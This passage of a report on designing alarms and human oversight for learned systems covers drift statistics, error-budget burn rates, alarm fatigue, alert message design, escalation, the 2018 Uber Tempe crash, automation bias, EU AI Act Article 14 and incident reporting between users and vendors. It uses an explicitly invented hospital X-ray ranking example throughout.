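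The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires weaker evidence for each feature than Bonferroni does when many features change together, for example when a faulty data pipeline distorts 20 at once. It sorts the *m* results by *p*-value (the probability of seeing so large a difference by chance), from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th *p*-value is at most *k*/*m* × 5%, and reports the first *k* results. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of any false alarm is still 5% per round of tests.

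A team can also wait for confirmation, for example by raising an alarm only when the same feature fails three hourly tests in a row. If each test uses new data, the expected number of false alarms falls from 60 a day to 1,200 × 0.05³ = 0.15 a day, or about one a week. Alarms about real changes then arrive two hours later.

On millions of requests, a test will detect a change far too small to matter, and none of these methods helps with this. The team therefore needs a minimum size of change as well as a significance level.

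Measures without a significance level can raise false alarms too. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features and no drift. One of the detectors was the population stability index (PSI), with ten bins and the common alarm threshold of 0.2:

| Cases per day | Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
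| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |

Fifty cases in ten bins leave five per bin on average, and chance makes such small counts uneven. The exact figures come from a single data set, but their direction is expected. A scanner that takes 25 X-rays a day would need eight days to collect 200. The tables give the same numbers with and without the Bonferroni correction, so the results don't support Singh's conclusion that it reduces false alarms from the other detectors.

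### Error budgets and burn rates

Engineers who run large online services use a different method to decide when to interrupt someone about a problem. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* starts from a service-level objective (SLO), such as "99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days". The 0.1% of requests that may fail is the error budget. An alarm should go off only when failures are using up this budget too fast.

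An obvious rule would be to alert whenever more than 0.1% of requests fail in ten minutes. Google points out that a team could receive 144 such alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet its objective. The burn rate avoids this by comparing the current error rate with the one the budget allows:

burn rate = error rate / (1 − objective)

share of budget used = burn rate × duration / budget period

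At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. At 14.4, which for this service means that 1.44% of requests fail, one hour uses 14.4 × 1 / 720 = 2% of the budget, because 30 days have 720 hours. Google suggests these starting values:

| Burn rate | Long window | Short window | Budget used | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | Page |
| 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | Page |
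| 3 | 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% | Ticket |
| 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | Ticket |

A page interrupts the engineer on call immediately. The monitoring system sends one only when the burn rate, the speed at which the service uses up its allowed errors, exceeds its limit over both a long and a short time window. The alarm depends on this speed because faster damage needs a more urgent response. The long window ensures that the problem is big enough, and the short one stops the alarm soon after the problem ends.

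The usual values don't work for many learned components, which make far more errors than a web server. If the objective is that 90% of answers are correct, the burn rate can't exceed 10 even when every answer is wrong. That is below the usual threshold for the one-hour alarm, so the alarm could never fire, as Google notes for a 90% availability target. With a 95% objective, the alarm would fire only if 72% of all answers in an hour were wrong. One broken scanner out of 80 handles 1.25% of the images, far too few to trigger it.

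One solution is to set the objective for an outcome that should almost never occur. The hospital group could require that radiologists read 99% of urgent X-rays within 30 minutes. If 40 X-rays a day are urgent, the budget is 12 late readings in 30 days. This covers faults anywhere in the chain, including the scanner and the worklist, but the warning comes too late for the patient whose X-ray was delayed. With fewer than two urgent X-rays an hour on average, a single late one also sends the hourly burn rate above 14.4. Google discusses the same effect in services with little traffic and accepts that investigating every failure can make sense if each one is serious.

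### When the correct answers arrive late

A web server reports a failed request immediately, but the hospital can't count an error until the radiologist's report arrives. Suppose reports arrive six hours after the X-ray. If a fault begins at 2 am with a burn rate of 14.4, the first evidence arrives at 8 am and the one-hour window fills at 9 am. By then the fault has used 14% of the monthly error budget, compared with 2% if errors could be counted immediately.

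The calculation should assign each error to the hour when the model made it, not the hour when the radiologist's report arrived. Otherwise, clearing a backlog on Monday morning will look like a burst of errors. Counts for the most recent hours will still be incomplete, and misranked urgent X-rays are among the last errors to be counted because they wait at the bottom of the worklist.

It therefore makes sense to base the page on signals that are available immediately, such as the pooled flags per scanner, and the slow ticket on confirmed errors. The team can also use the confirmed errors to check whether the fast signals work well. If a month of reports shows that the pooled alarm missed a fault, the team can lower the alarm's threshold.

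Artificial traffic, which Google suggests, would let the hospital check some outputs against known answers without waiting. The hospital could send a stored X-ray of a collapsed lung through the system every hour and raise an alarm if the image gets a low score. The image has to enter in the scanner's current format, before the conversion step, or the test will miss the fault. Google warns that artificial requests cover only a small part of what real users do, and that their success can hide failures of real requests if both are counted in the same statistics.

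### Evidence on alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue occurs when people who have received too many needless alarms respond more slowly or not at all. Much of the evidence comes from intensive care. IEC 60601-1-8, the standard for medical alarms, defines an alarm as actionable if someone should intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's decline. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms* reports that fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms meet that definition.

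Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,212 hours of data from 49 newborns, nearly all premature, in a Nairobi hospital (*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*). The monitors, which measure blood oxygen and pulse, produced 565,413 clinical alarms, an average of 35 per baby per hour, and 87% of the alarms lasted 30 seconds or less.

Many of the alarms had no obvious response. The monitors sounded when oxygen saturation rose above 96%, which matters mainly for babies receiving extra oxygen that a nurse can turn down. The study protocol recommended switching off this upper limit for the other babies, but staff did not do so consistently, and high readings caused 57% of the oxygen alarms. Masabo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a 15-second delay cut alarms by 70%. They counted alarms but did not observe staff, so they could not measure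 how much fatigue the alarms caused.

Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025) observed staff in a children's and an adult intensive care unit in Israel for *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*. Pairs of observers recorded 723 alarms in 43 half-hour sessions, before and after the hospital allowed nurses to set alarm limits themselves. Any visible reaction counted as a response, even a glance at the monitor. In the children's unit the response rate rose from 65% to 69%, a difference that chance could easily explain. For the adult unit, the abstract reports an unchanged 50%, while the results table shows a fall from 64% to 45%. The study provides little evidence on whether the new policy worked, because these figures conflict, there was no comparison unit, and the two rounds were about a year and a half apart. The low response rates are more informative. By the table's figures, between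 31% and 55% of the monitor alarms brought no visible reaction, although the researchers had already excluded alarms they judged irrelevant.

Surveys suggest a link between false alarms and fatigue. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, the average fatigue score was 27.6 among nurses who estimated that less than 30% of alarms were non-actionable, and 35.4 among those who estimated more than 70%. Fatigue may instead be the cause, if tired nurses judge more alarms to be needless. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, 69 of 92 intensive-care staff in São Paulo agreed that frequent false alarms reduce attention or response.

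The evidence from teams that run learned components is more limited. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, who reported that alert thresholds are hard to set and that monitoring adds to their workload and causes alert fatigue. These findings are opinions rather than counts of alarms received or ignored. An engineer who gets 60 drift alerts a day probably reacts much as a nurse does to frequent alarms, but lacks a check as direct as looking at the patient to see whether an alarm is true.

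### Sensitive alarms or few alarms

The case for sensitive alarms is that a false alarm costs a few minutes and a missed one can cost a life. If *p* is the probability that a signal is genuine, *M* the harm that a response would prevent and *F* the cost of a needless response, an alarm is worthwhile when:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

For single X-ray flags, *p* is about 8%, so raising an alarm for each one makes sense only if preventing one misranking is worth more than 11 needless checks. If a technician needs ten minutes per check, the 109 daily flags take 18 hours, or two hours for each misranked image found. Most people would think two hours of checking justified to find a collapsed lung, but not a sprained wrist.

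This formula leaves out alarm fatigue, the main argument for having few alarms. Suppose a sensitive setting catches 90% of faults but sounds so often that staff respond to half of its alarms. It then prevents harm in 45% of cases. A stricter setting that catches 70% of faults but gets a response 90% of the time prevents harm in 63%. These percentages are invented, but response rates near 50% are realistic given the Israeli observations.

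Software doesn't get alarm fatigue, so the hospital can let it respond to a very sensitive threshold without an alarm. This suits cases where a miss would be grave and the response takes few resources and is easy to undo, such as moving an X-ray up the list. When a miss would be grave and only a person can respond, the hospital should accept more false alarms and provide enough staff to check them. When a miss would only waste some money, the threshold can be less sensitive, or the signal can wait for a scheduled review. *From perception to response*, a review of wearable monitors for hospital patients, found that reviewing trends without alarms reduced the immediate burden but moved the work to scheduled checks, which nurses had to carry out and document.

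The alarm threshold can also be based on how many alarms staff can handle. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* compares a learned model with older warning scores. The researchers set the model's threshold so that it raises no more alarms per occupied bed and day than each older score does at its usual threshold. They then compare how many of the observations before a cardiac arrest each method flags. This keeps the model from looking better just because it raises more alarms.

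ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms* warns that some of the alarms a team would remove as duplicates or noise identify the root cause of a larger disturbance. In the hospital group, for example, a message about a changed image format might look like a harmless technical detail.

Exceptions also tend to stay in place after the reasons for them have gone. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. When a rule raises too many false alarms, a maintainer can add an exclusion that makes it ignore a certain program or account. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long in rules that were the collection's only protection against a given technique, which suggests that nobody reviewed them by importance.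 Many may still be justified, and the study did not count missed attacks. But adding an exclusion quickly stops the false alarms, while removing one requires finding out why it is there, and Dhananjeyan and Kumaran observe that nobody is responsible for doing this.

The same could happen at the hospital. A technician mutes the alarm for scanner 3 while an engineer replaces a part, and forgets to turn it back on. Six weeks later the software update arrives, and the pooled count passes eight flags before breakfast, but no alarm sounds. If every mute had an expiry date, the alarm would return unless somebody renewed the exception and gave a reason. Setting the date would have taken the technician a few seconds.

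## What an operator needs from an alarm in order to act

An alarm can sound without prompting a useful response. *Evaluation of the Characteristics and Machine Learning-Based Identification Accuracy*, a study of hospital alarm sounds, cites a 2017 survey of incidents and near misses involving problems with alarms on patient monitors and other equipment. The alarm had gone off in about 40% of these cases. Har-El's *A.1 General guidance*, a copy of the guidance to the medical alarm standard IEC 60601-1-8, says an alarm should make people more likely to notice the problem and respond correctly.

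### A poor alarm and a good one

Suppose the invented hospital's pooled monitor counts its eighth flag for scanner 3 at 10:40. A data scientist who is used to writing for colleagues might have set it up to send the technician this message:

> WARNING: distribution shift in output of model 2.3. PSI 0.22, p < 0.001.

A better message would be:

> Urgent X-rays from scanner 3 may be waiting too long. Switch scanner 3 to arrival order by 10:50. [Switch now] Since 02:14 today, 8 of its 9 images have been too dark for the model that ranks X-rays. The software has moved those 8 to the top of the list, but the other image, taken at 10:31, is still near the bottom. If it shows a collapsed lung, the patient could come to harm from 11:01. Nine of the last ten alarms of this kind were real faults.

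The first message gives only a statistic about the model. A technician can't tell from a PSI of 0.22 whether any patient is affected, and may phone the model's developer even though the problem is with the scanner. The second message describes what is wrong in the hospital and points to the scanner.

The technician can use the starting time, 02:14, to work out which images may need rechecking. The time is also a clue to the cause, since the scanner's software update ran that night.

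Both messages include a number to indicate how reliable the alarm is, but operators can easily misread "p < 0.001" as a 99.9% certainty that the alarm is right. It means only that chance would rarely produce such a difference. The record of the last ten alarms is easier to use, if somebody checks afterwards which alarms were real.

The consequence and the deadline help the technician decide whether to drop other work. The deadline is the latest time to decide, which is earlier than the time when harm is expected. A patient with a collapsed lung can wait 30 minutes, until 11:01, and acting on the alarm takes 11 minutes, so the technician has to decide by 10:50. If the message gave only 11:01, a decision at 10:55 would seem early enough.

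Lastly, only the second message includes an action to take. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) requires alerts to give an airliner's crew the information they need to identify the problem and determine what to do, if anything. The accompanying guidance, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), adds that an alert should lead the crew to the correct checklist, which some aircraft display automatically.

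Instructions matter more when faults are rare. If a hospital group has four real scanner faults a year and 20 technicians share the work, each handles one about every five years, and few would remember the procedure.

More text also takes longer to read. The good message takes perhaps half a minute, which is fine when the operator has ten minutes to decide, but too long in a car or a cockpit. For the most urgent dangers, such as flying into the ground, the FAA recommends a distinctive voice message or tone for each condition, so that pilots don't have to look at another display first. "Pull up" gives the action but leaves out the cause and the degree of certainty. Designers of longer messages can likewise put the action near the top.

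### Priority from consequence and available time

An operator with several alarms has to know which to deal with first. The FAA rule sorts flight-deck alerts by how soon the crew must know about a condition and how soon they must respond:

| Level | Crew must know | Crew must respond | Usual colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
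| Advisory | Not necessarily at once | Possibly later | Any colour except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. An advisory normally needs only a visual message where the crew check from time to time. Green is unsuitable for an advisory because it usually means everything is normal.

IEC 60601-1-8 derives priority from two questions: how bad the result could be if nobody responds, and how quickly the harm could develop.

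| Possible result | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low or no alarm |

According to Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2*, another part of the guidance, "immediate" means harm within seconds to several minutes, "prompt" means several to many minutes, and "delayed" means many minutes to hours. For example, a stopped heart is an immediate problem, and the failure of a pump that supplies routine fluids is a delayed one.

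An amendment by the standards body IEC (2020) links each priority level to how the alarm should affect the operator's work. A high-priority alarm should interrupt what the person is doing. A medium-priority alarm should make them rearrange their current work, and a low-priority one should affect only later plans. Under the amendment, a high-priority alarm about something that can wait is non-actionable, even if the alarm is true, because its priority was wrong.

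A collapsed lung can kill, and 30 minutes lies somewhere between "prompt" and "delayed", so an alarm about a delayed X-ray could be high or medium priority. The software has already moved eight of the nine images, which reduces the remaining risk, so medium is probably enough. Har-El recommends the lowest priority that the risk analysis allows. If the automatic step failed, the same fault would warrant a high-priority alarm.

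An alarm's priority can also change with the situation. FAA guidance lets designers hold back an alert during phases of flight when responding to it would be dangerous.

The highest-priority alarms are often for the situations in which a person is least likely to succeed. *Design of a novel multifunction decision support/alerting system for in-patient acute care* (Colquhoun, Davis and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition of "immediate" under which a person usually has too little time to correct the problem. Har-El therefore calls automatic protection highly desirable, if not essential, where a person would respond too late even with a well-designed alarm.

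### Routing, acknowledgement and escalation

A clear message is useless if it goes to someone who is off duty. The system that Colquhoun and colleagues describe can produce 48 kinds of alert about hospital patients. It can look up who is on each patient's care team and page or text the responsible person about the most serious alerts. In an earlier 17-month study of a simpler version on a surgical ward, 88% of the alerts were actionable. That is a good result, but Colquhoun and colleagues say the system's value for the sickest patients still needs study, and some of them work for the company that makes it.

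IEC's *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2014) describes how an alarm can move from one person to another:

1. A device detects a problem, such as low oxygen in a patient's blood, and sends an alarm to a central program.
2. The program looks up who is responsible for the patient and alerts nurse A.
3. Nurse A is busy and rejects responsibility.
4. The program redirects the alarm to nurse B, who accepts.
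5. The program tells the device, which can pause its sound.
6. Nurse B adjusts the oxygen supply, and the alarm ends when the patient's level recovers.

If nobody accepts or rejects the alarm within a set time, the program records that the operator isn't responding. It can then escalate the alarm by alerting someone else or raising its priority.

The waiting time has to be short enough that the last person alerted can still decide before the deadline. Suppose the deadline is 10:50 and the hospital's program waits three minutes for each person. It alerts the first technician at 10:40, the second at 10:43 and the radiologist on duty at 10:46, who still has four minutes to decide. With a five-minute wait, the radiologist wouldn't get the message until 10:50. A "reject" button helps because a technician who can't leave a patient can pass the alarm on in seconds. Alerting all three at once would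 be faster still, but each might assume that another was dealing with it.

Acknowledging an alarm does not mean accepting responsibility for it. As the IEC defines it, acknowledgement only silences the alarm's sound, either for a set time or until the condition ends. A technician might acknowledge an alarm to finish a phone call, then forget about the scanner. The program should therefore check whether scanner 3 is in arrival order by 10:50, whether or not anyone has acknowledged the alarm. The IEC recommends escalation when a condition stays uncorrected for too long, and the FAA wants pilots to be able to recall a message they have cleared while its cause persists.

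### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds:

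| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | LiDAR detects her as an unknown object, which the system assumes is standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
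| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognises an emergency, but suppresses braking for one second and gives no alarm |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the system plans to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The car detected the woman early but never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking towards the car's lane. It also wasn't designed to handle pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

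Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The pause was meant to give the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator received no signal that it had begun. When the pause ended, the system still would not brake hard. Its braking limit was too low to prevent the collision, and its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

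The operator had been looking down for about five seconds, towards a phone streaming a video. She looked up about one second before the impact, so she was already looking at the road when the alarm sounded. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

An alarm at the moment the system recognised the emergency would also have come late. The car was then about 22 metres away and needed almost 21 metres to stop under full braking, so the operator would have had to brake within about a tenth of a second to avoid a collision. Braking after 0.7 seconds, a fast reaction, would have cut the speed at impact from the actual 39 mph to roughly 30 mph.

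The Volvo's own collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, according to a simulation by Volvo, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever the automated system was driving. The car was 50 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact. Full braking would have used about 22 metres, leaving 28 metres, or 1.4 seconds, to react, which is less than most people need. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies, mostly in driving simulators, and found an average take-over time of 2.7 seconds. The averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device, and faster if the request to take over included a sound or vibration and not only a visual message. People in a simulator usually expect something to happen, so drivers on real roads may well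 be slower.

Volvo's automatic emergency brake did not depend on the operator's reaction. In the simulation it prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre repeated the situation on a track with a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

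The same operator had responded well to an alarm about 19 minutes before the crash. The automated system signalled that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. Three seconds' notice of the pedestrian might have been enough for a similar response, but the system recognised the danger much too late to provide it. Its repeated changes of classification were a sign of trouble, though, and a rule could have used them to trigger a caution or slow the car. That rule might also have produced many false alarms.

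### What has changed since the crash

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with a redesigned system. The NTSB reports that it now kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, allowed for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and could brake to soften an unavoidable collision. Uber phased out the one-second pause and left Volvo's warning and emergency brake on. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

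The company also put a second operator back in each car, about a year after cutting the crew to one. A new camera detected when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, then alerted them and sent a report to a supervisor. The old cars had cameras too, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. In the Tempe car, the operator had spent 34% of the driving time looking down.

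Uber sold its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora, in 2021. Companies such as Waymo now carry passengers with no one in the driver's seat, so their cars must handle an emergency without someone on board to take the wheel within seconds.

### Over-reliance and disuse

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. If a technician did the same with the hospital group's single-image flags, of which about 8% are correct, they would check about 8% of the flags and find, on average, less than one of the day's nine misranked images. Operators may do better if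 they can tell which alarms look serious.

Over-reliance occurs when people follow a wrong output. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

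Training may not remove the effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI. Each doctor received six written cases along with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no errors.

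These experiments tested advice about individual patients, not alarms about a faulty model. But they suggest that removing a low urgency score from the screen until somebody has fixed the scanner would be safer than leaving it there with a small note that it may be wrong.

### Stating uncertainty and giving explanations

Showing uncertainty can help if it tells people when to pay attention. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs*, had 59 people use a simulated automated car in snow. Those who saw a display of how well the car could currently drive itself took control faster when necessary than those who didn't, even though they spent more time looking away from the road.

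The display in that study tracked the driving conditions. If a model is confidently wrong, its stated certainty will mislead people, as it would have with the dark X-rays. The monitor's record, such as nine real faults in ten alarms, does not depend on the model's confidence, but the record still needs updating when the equipment or the patients change.

The evidence that explanations help is weaker. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital clinicians on descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, including their chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with an explanation, which was an image highlighting the areas the model had used. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without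 explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that chance could easily account for. The explanations therefore did not clearly reduce the harm, even though some of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

With an explanation of this kind, the operator has to judge the model's reasoning, often in a hurry. "Eight of nine images are too dark" is easier to use because the technician can open an image and look. The most useful explanation in an alarm is probably a fact the recipient can check before the deadline.

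### Can anyone supervise a system that rarely fails?

All this advice assumes that somebody is ready to respond. Critics of human supervision argue that a good automated system makes this unlikely. Its operator goes for weeks without seeing a failure, stops watching closely and loses practice, so even a perfect alarm reaches someone who doesn't understand the situation. The NTSB largely agrees, calling people "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures and noting that they are worse at detecting failures when these are rare.

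In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simplified simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The participants had to catch the faults the system missed. They caught about 33% when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it varied. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they did well under both conditions.

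That last result partly supports giving a supervisor nothing else to do, but laboratory sessions are short. The Uber operator had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and boredom may be one reason people look for a second task.

A better reply to the objection is to change what the person has to do. In Tempe, Uber relied on the operator to detect the danger, decide and act within a few seconds. At the hospital, the monitor detects the problem and the software moves most of the images, so the technician has only one decision to make and ten minutes to make it. The objection is much weaker there, because the technician doesn't have to watch the model between alarms.

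Practice can help with the loss of skill. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster if they had already experienced a take-over in the same experiment. The hospital could run a drill twice a year in which a technician receives a realistic alarm and switches a test worklist. But drills don't give the operator more time to respond, so the objection still holds where the response has to come within a second or two.

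### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and its setting. Developers can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

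- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or a similar procedure

The article covers much of what a good alarm provides, but it doesn't specify what a message must contain or set a response time. It requires a specific number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. In that case, with some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The requirement to be aware of over-reliance is also modest, given that the doctors in Pakistan followed wrong advice after a course on AI.

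A system could therefore have a stop button and clear instructions but still give its operator too little time to use them. Whether such oversight counts as "effective" is debatable, but a developer could make a much better case with measured response times than with a description of the button.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is easy to overlook. If the hospital's technician needs a manager's permission to switch scanner 3 to arrival order, and the manager is in a meeting until 11, the technician can't meet the 10:50 deadline.

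## How warnings travel between those who use a model and those who built it

When the invented hospital's technician switches scanner 3 to arrival order, the patients are safe for the moment, but the conversion program still darkens every image from that scanner. Suppose the vendor that developed the ranking model also wrote this program. The vendor's engineers can repair it once somebody at the hospital reports the fault.

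The vendor can also compare its customers, which no single hospital can do. Suppose a fault misranks one X-ray in 2,000, and 60 hospitals each take 100 X-rays a day. Staff at one hospital would see the fault about once every 20 days and would probably take it for an ordinary mistake by the model. Across all 60 hospitals it would happen three times a day, so after a month the vendor could have 90 cases to search for a common cause. This works only if hospitals report individual mistakes, and few people report a mistake that looks like bad luck.

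### What a useful report contains

A message such as "the ranking seems off today" gives an engineer nothing to work with. The hospital's report needs at least six items:

| Item | Hospital's report |
|---|---|
| Versions | Model 2.3, conversion program 5.0, scanner software 8.2 |
| Time span | From 02:14 today, still continuing |
| Affected cases | 8 of 9 images from scanner 3, none of 31 from the other scanners |
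| Examples | X-ray 4711 before and after conversion, patient's name removed; score 0.04, collapsed lung |
| Local changes | Scanner 3 went from software 8.1 to 8.2 overnight |
| Action taken | Scanner 3 in arrival order; conversion program left as it was |

If the model also reads regularly updated data, as Cloudflare's did with its feature file, the report should give the version of that data too.

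"8 of 9" is far more useful than "8", which could be a small share of a busy day. The 31 normal images make a general fault in the model unlikely. With the original file of X-ray 4711, an engineer can rerun the conversion and reproduce the fault. The last line matters because if the hospital had gone back to the old scanner software without telling the vendor, the vendor would see normal scores and might wrongly close the case.

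AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, includes a similar sample report in its guide to monitoring AI systems after sale. In it, a smart insulin pump that normally makes about 45 predictions a minute suddenly makes 3,640. The report describes the anomaly, when it began, how many pumps have it, what harm it did and what the staff have done so far. It adds the pump's settings at the time, an extract from its logs and the supervisors' notes. It also explains what the pump is for, since some readers won't know, and AESIA wants that part filled in beforehand. The hospital's software could also fill in the versions and counts, leaving the technician to write only the last two lines.

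### One report and 26 hospitals

Telemetry reaches the vendor without anyone having to notice a problem, and it includes the cases that went well. Suppose 40 of the vendor's 60 customers send a daily summary of versions and average scores, and 26 of those 40 have scanners of this make. The hospital's report suggests which versions to compare:

| Scanner software | Conversion program | Hospitals | Average urgency score |
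|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | 4.9 | 8 | 0.30 |
| 8.1 | 5.0 | 12 | 0.30 |
| 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 8.2 | 5.0 | 5 | 0.09 |

Scores are low only when scanner software 8.2 is used with conversion program 5.0. The reporting hospital couldn't have discovered this itself, because none of its scanners combine 8.2 with the older conversion program, 4.9. Going back to 4.9 looks like a quick remedy, but the evidence for it comes from one hospital. An engineer should first run some stored 8.2 images through 4.9. Four other hospitals have the same fault and may not know it. The 20 customers that send no summaries may have it too, and the vendor can only find out by asking them.

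### Advisories, rollbacks and recalls

An advisory tells customers about a fault and what to do until the vendor repairs it. Here it could be short: "If you use scanner software 8.2 with conversion program 5.0, switch those scanners to arrival order now. Recheck X-rays taken since the scanner update. Next message by 16:00." A hospital can tell from the first sentence whether it is affected. The instruction to recheck is easy to forget, but it is needed because a repair doesn't help with X-rays the model has already misranked.

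Early notices usually contain less detail. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice of 27 October, named a model and three affected services but not the fault. "Degraded performance" could mean slow answers or wrong ones, which customers would handle quite differently. The notice was only minutes old, so the staff may have known no more. Customers could still take it as a reason to check their own measurements.

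A rollback returns the system to an earlier version. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers can do this for everyone at once, but if the software runs on the hospitals' servers, each hospital may have to install the old version itself. Rollbacks can also go wrong. OpenAI describes an outage in which a rollback restored ChatGPT and other services, but an undetected bug in the deployment system then led to a second failure.

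A recall takes a faulty version out of use everywhere. Users don't have to send software back, but the vendor needs a list of who runs which version, and confirmation from each affected user that the faulty one is no longer in use. If only 52 of 60 hospitals confirm by evening, for example, someone has to phone the other eight.

The vendor should save the faulty version and its logs before changing anything, or it may never find the cause. According to another AESIA guide, as summarized on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, a provider that wants to make changes after a serious incident must first inform the authorities if those changes could affect the search for causes. The hospital can switch scanner 3 to arrival order immediately, because this doesn't change the vendor's software.

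### Anthropic's three faults of August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a silent failure from the developer's side. In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Its engineers found three overlapping faults, all in the infrastructure that runs the models:

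| Fault | Began | Requests affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Out-of-place characters in answers | 25 August | Some to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; no share published | Rollback on 2 September |
| Likely words dropped from consideration | 26 August | Some to Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4; no share published | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

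Anthropic was preparing servers on which Sonnet 4 could take in a million tokens (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word). Some shorter requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributes requests among its servers sent many more to the wrong ones. During one hour on 31 August, the share of requests sent to the wrong servers reached 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

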